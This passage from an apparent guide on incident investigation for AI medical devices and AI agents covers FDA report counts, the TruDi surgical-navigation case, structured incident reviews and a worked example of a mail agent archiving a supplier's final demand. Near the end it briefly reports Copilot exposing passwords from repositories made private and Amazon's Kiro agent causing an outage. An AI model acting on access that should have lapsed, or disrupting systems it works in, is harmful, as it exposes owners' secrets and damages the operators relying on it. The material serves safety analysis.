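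Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. They aren't necessarily the most dangerous, because they may be widely used or their makers may be unusually conscientious about reporting problems. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

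Babic and colleagues also found that the database's categories were often misleading. Both events recorded as deaths came from relatives who told the glucose meter's maker about a death but did not link it to the device. Some of the meter's "malfunctions" were user mistakes, including one case in which the user had used expired test strips.

The location of the event was missing from all 943 reports, and in 73% of them it was unclear whether the reporter was a health professional. Location is one of the most useful facts for an investigator looking for use-environment mismatch, but it is also missing from 90.1% of reports on other devices.

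Even people who read the full reports often can't tell whether AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) covers 429 reports, of which 108 were potentially related to AI. Another 148, or 34.5%, had too little information to judge whether they were.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied recalls in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, combining FDA reports on 903 devices with safety notices from 18 European countries. Makers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, compared with 31 of the other 872. After adjustment for other characteristics, a usage problem was associated with about three times the rate of recall (hazard ratio 3.33, 95% credible interval 0.97 to 10.71).

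Ren and colleagues conclude that usage problems most often triggered recalls, but their data show only that the same devices had both. The counts are also close, with 12 recalled devices for usage, 11 for software and 10 for wrong or unexpected output. Devices with reports marked "insufficient information" had nearly the same raised rate of recall (3.09), and missing information presumably didn't trigger those recalls. Devices with many reports of any kind may simply be more likely to be recalled.

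### TruDi and the limits of counting

A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), shows how hard it is to determine a cause from the number of failure reports. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury during the device's first three years or so on the market. Its maker, Acclarent, added machine learning in 2021. Since then, the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least 10 people had been injured by November 2025.

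Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had misled surgeons about where their instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after injuries to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system, its AI and any alleged injury. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

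Eight reports in three years is about 2.7 a year, and 100 in four years is 25 a year, so the rate rose about ninefold. But the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = operations × probability of a problem × probability that somebody reports it

If surgeons used TruDi three times as often after 2021 and were three times as likely to report a problem, reports would rise ninefold even if the system were just as safe. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one event. Without the number of operations, nobody can tell how much of the increase is due to greater danger.

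Even a real increase in danger wouldn't show that machine learning caused it. Acclarent described the AI as identifying parts of the patient's anatomy and calculating the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon had chosen. Displaying the instrument's position sounds like a separate function. To find out whether the new software affected that function, an investigator could measure the position error on a model skull with the AI features on and off.

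Integra is right that the reports can't establish a cause, but for the same reason they can't rule out a software fault. Only the logs, the software versions and tests like the one with the skull could show whether the software was at fault.

At least 16 reports claimed that the AI in Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. It told Reuters that the device had missed only one event and that some of the others involved the display of data. Both explanations could easily describe the same incident, because a confusing display can confuse users. Medtronic declined to explain every case fully.

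The FDA has had fewer specialists to investigate such questions. Tuoi Tre News reported that one of the agency's main units for AI in devices lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists early in 2025. The agency's device officials said in October 2026 that they were focused on restaffing, according to RAPS's *Tarver*.

### Reviewing a single incident

Counts can't show what caused a failure, so somebody has to investigate individual cases. Surgeons have long done this at morbidity and mortality conferences, where colleagues go through a case that went badly and look for what to change. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar reviews for AI in hospitals. Reviewers would look for where the risk entered and how it spread, without having to decide whether the AI or the clinician was to blame.

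The clinician who notices the failure records the AI tool, the situation, the input, the output, what a safe output would have been, and the actual or potential harm. An investigator then adds technical details, such as the model version, the settings, the source of the data, and whether existing monitoring should have caught the problem. If a log is missing, the investigator continues the review and treats the missing log as a weakness to fix.

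Reviewers then classify the case in four parts. One of the proposal's examples concerns methotrexate, which patients with rheumatoid arthritis normally take once a week and which can be fatal if taken daily.

| Part | Methotrexate example |
|---|---|
| Trigger: what exposed the weakness | The patient's old records gave no frequency, and the pill bottle said "daily" |
| Mechanism: how the risk arose | The model accepted the bottle's instruction |
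| Clinical pathway: how it affected care | The model recommended a daily refill |
| Corrective action: what to change | An automatic check on the frequency, and a pharmacist's review |

Separating the trigger from the mechanism is useful because it suggests two places for a fix. The clinic could get better records or add a check that works even when the records are bad.

The evidence for the method is thin so far. Two clinicians applied the four-part classification to five cases and agreed every time, but both had helped to write the proposal. The cases were written scenarios given to language models, and the model's output contained an error each time. No clinician misread a screen or ignored a warning, so the exercise hardly tested the method on failures that involve people, which are the kind it was designed for. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs testing in real institutions.

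Incident reports need a few more entries when an AI agent is involved. According to Wang and colleagues, the two main public databases of AI incidents don't record how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, or who was harmed. Without these entries, a reader can't tell whether a person had a realistic chance to prevent the harm.

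### A final demand in the archive

Suppose the mailbox agent has been running for four months when a supplier calls to say it has stopped deliveries. The supplier's final demand for payment has been in the archive for three weeks. The office manager suspects a temp who was working the day it was archived.

Before anyone fixes anything, the company preserves the evidence. It disables the agent's account and saves the message, the agent's log, its instructions, the list of safe senders, the mail rules and the model version. Restarting the agent could erase its history, and correcting the list could remove the cause before anyone has seen it. The company should save everything the same day because the developer may install a new model at any time.

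The form might then look like this:

| Entry | What the company finds |
|---|---|
| Approved use | Archive newsletters and automatic notices |
| Actual use | Archived a final demand |
| Autonomy | The agent archives mail from listed senders without asking |
| Last human input | The manager edited the list 22 working days earlier, about 3,300 archived messages ago |
| Checkpoint | A Friday check of 40 archived messages out of about 750 |
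| Reversible? | The message, yes. The missed delivery, no. |
| Who suffered | The company, and customers waiting for their orders |
| Missing evidence | The log doesn't show which model version was running |

Investigators should classify a failure before assigning blame. According to the log, the agent archived the demand at 8:04 a.m., before the temp had arrived. The supplier had started sending its bills from its newsletter address, which was on the safe list. The agent archives the message again when the company replays it, but marks the same text as urgent in all 20 attempts when the company sends it from an unlisted address.

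So the model can recognise the demand, and the cause is in the deployment configuration, which set the agent to archive everything from a listed sender. The supplier's change of address triggered the failure. Nobody found the message in the Friday check, which had only about a 5% chance of including it.

The company should also search the archive for other urgent messages from listed senders. If one supplier has changed its address, others may have too, and their deadlines may not have passed.

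**Update the risk table.** The agent now has to check the content of each message before it checks the sender, and leave anything urgent in the inbox. The table gets a row for something the agent does alone:

| ID | Agent's action | Possible breakdown | Hazardous situation | Potential harm | Severity | Critical | Safeguard | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Archives mail from a listed sender | Treats a final demand as a newsletter | Nobody reads the demand | The supplier stops deliveries or sues | 3 | **Yes** | The agent checks the content first and keeps urgent mail in the inbox | Demands sent from listed addresses |

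The company has to decide whether to retest. It had tested the agent on 300 mailboxes, but every demand in them came from an unlisted address, so it needs to rerun them with demands from listed ones. It doesn't need to bring in 15 new temps, because the inbox they see and the work they do will be the same as before. If the company had instead asked staff to read through the archive every afternoon, that would have been a new critical task, and it would have had to find out whether staff do it when the phone is ringing.

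### Changes that should reopen the analysis

An incident isn't the only reason to return to the risk table. The supplier's new address was a change in the use environment that nobody at the company had noticed, but many changes are easier to see coming:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The agent makes different mistakes, or so few that staff stop looking for them | The agent alone on test mailboxes, then staff a few weeks later |
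| New permission | A mistake that was easy to undo becomes permanent | The severity of every task, and the stop control |
| New user group | People have less training, or can't see or understand something that others could | The use specification, and a test with people from the new group |
| Operating system update | An alert or the stop control no longer works | The control on every kind of phone that staff use, on the day of the update |
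| New software or another agent in the same mailbox | Messages move before the first agent or the staff see them | A few test messages, followed from arrival to the person who should read them |

A maker should go through this list even when the FDA would accept a short summary of the change.

Permissions also need regular review, even when nobody has changed them. Wang and colleagues describe how Microsoft's Copilot could still return material, including passwords used by programs, from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. The permission remained after the reason for it had gone. An expiry date on each of the mailbox agent's permissions would force somebody to decide whether the agent still needs that permission.

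The best chance to prevent a repeat failure often comes after the first incident. Amazon tightened its review requirements only after its coding agent Kiro caused an outage that was at least the second such disruption within months.

Babic and colleagues suggest that makers of AI devices should tell the FDA every quarter if they have significantly updated the training data or changed the conditions of deployment. That would help the FDA interpret a sudden rise in reports. Quarterly notice is much too slow for users, because a phone update can silence an alert overnight. The mailbox company should ask its developer for notice before each new model, or for the right to keep the old one until it has tested the replacement.

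### Interfaces of unknown provenance

The company bought its agent and has no records of the underlying model's design or testing. Device makers have a similar problem with older products, many of which went on sale before the usability standard, IEC 62366-1, existed. The standard includes a shorter process for these products. It applies to a "user interface of unknown provenance", meaning an interface, or part of one, that was developed earlier and lacks adequate records of the standard's full process.

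On this route, the maker:

1. writes a use specification;
2. reviews complaints and incident reports from the field for signs of use errors;
3. identifies the hazards that those errors could lead to;
4. checks that the safeguards are adequate and adds any that are missing;
5. judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The maker doesn't have to run formative and summative evaluations of the old interface. If it changes part of the interface, the full process applies to that part.

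This is a sensible compromise for an infusion pump that hospitals have used for 15 years. The complaints may be incomplete, but thousands of nurses have used the pump under real conditions, and a test with 15 more nurses might add little. The mail program in the example is a similar case, since it has been on sale for years and its problems are widely known.

The standard's shorter route for interfaces of unknown provenance suits a bought-in model much less well. The model resembles such an interface because the buyer has no design records, and users have to deal with how it words things and when it requests input. But the shorter route accepts field experience in place of testing, and a model released last month has hardly any. Other companies' experience is of limited use because they use the model with different tools, permissions and staff. When the developer replaces the model, the company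 can no longer rely on its own experience either. By the standard's logic, a new version that words its proposals differently is a changed interface and needs the full process.

IEC 62304, the IEC's standard for medical device software, has a related category, "software of unknown provenance", that suits the model itself better. The device maker has to specify what it needs the component to do and what the component needs to run, and has to review any published list of the component's known faults. The company could likewise write down that the model must recognise a final demand from any sender, then ask the model's developer about known problems with long sessions, lost instructions and stop commands.

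The company can therefore use the first three steps of the shorter route, but it can't skip the tests. A lack of complaints about the model would prove very little, because many reports on AI devices lack basic details and many use errors are never reported. If the developer can't say which version was running on the morning the demand disappeared, the company can't reliably replay the failure, which is a good reason to choose a different developer.
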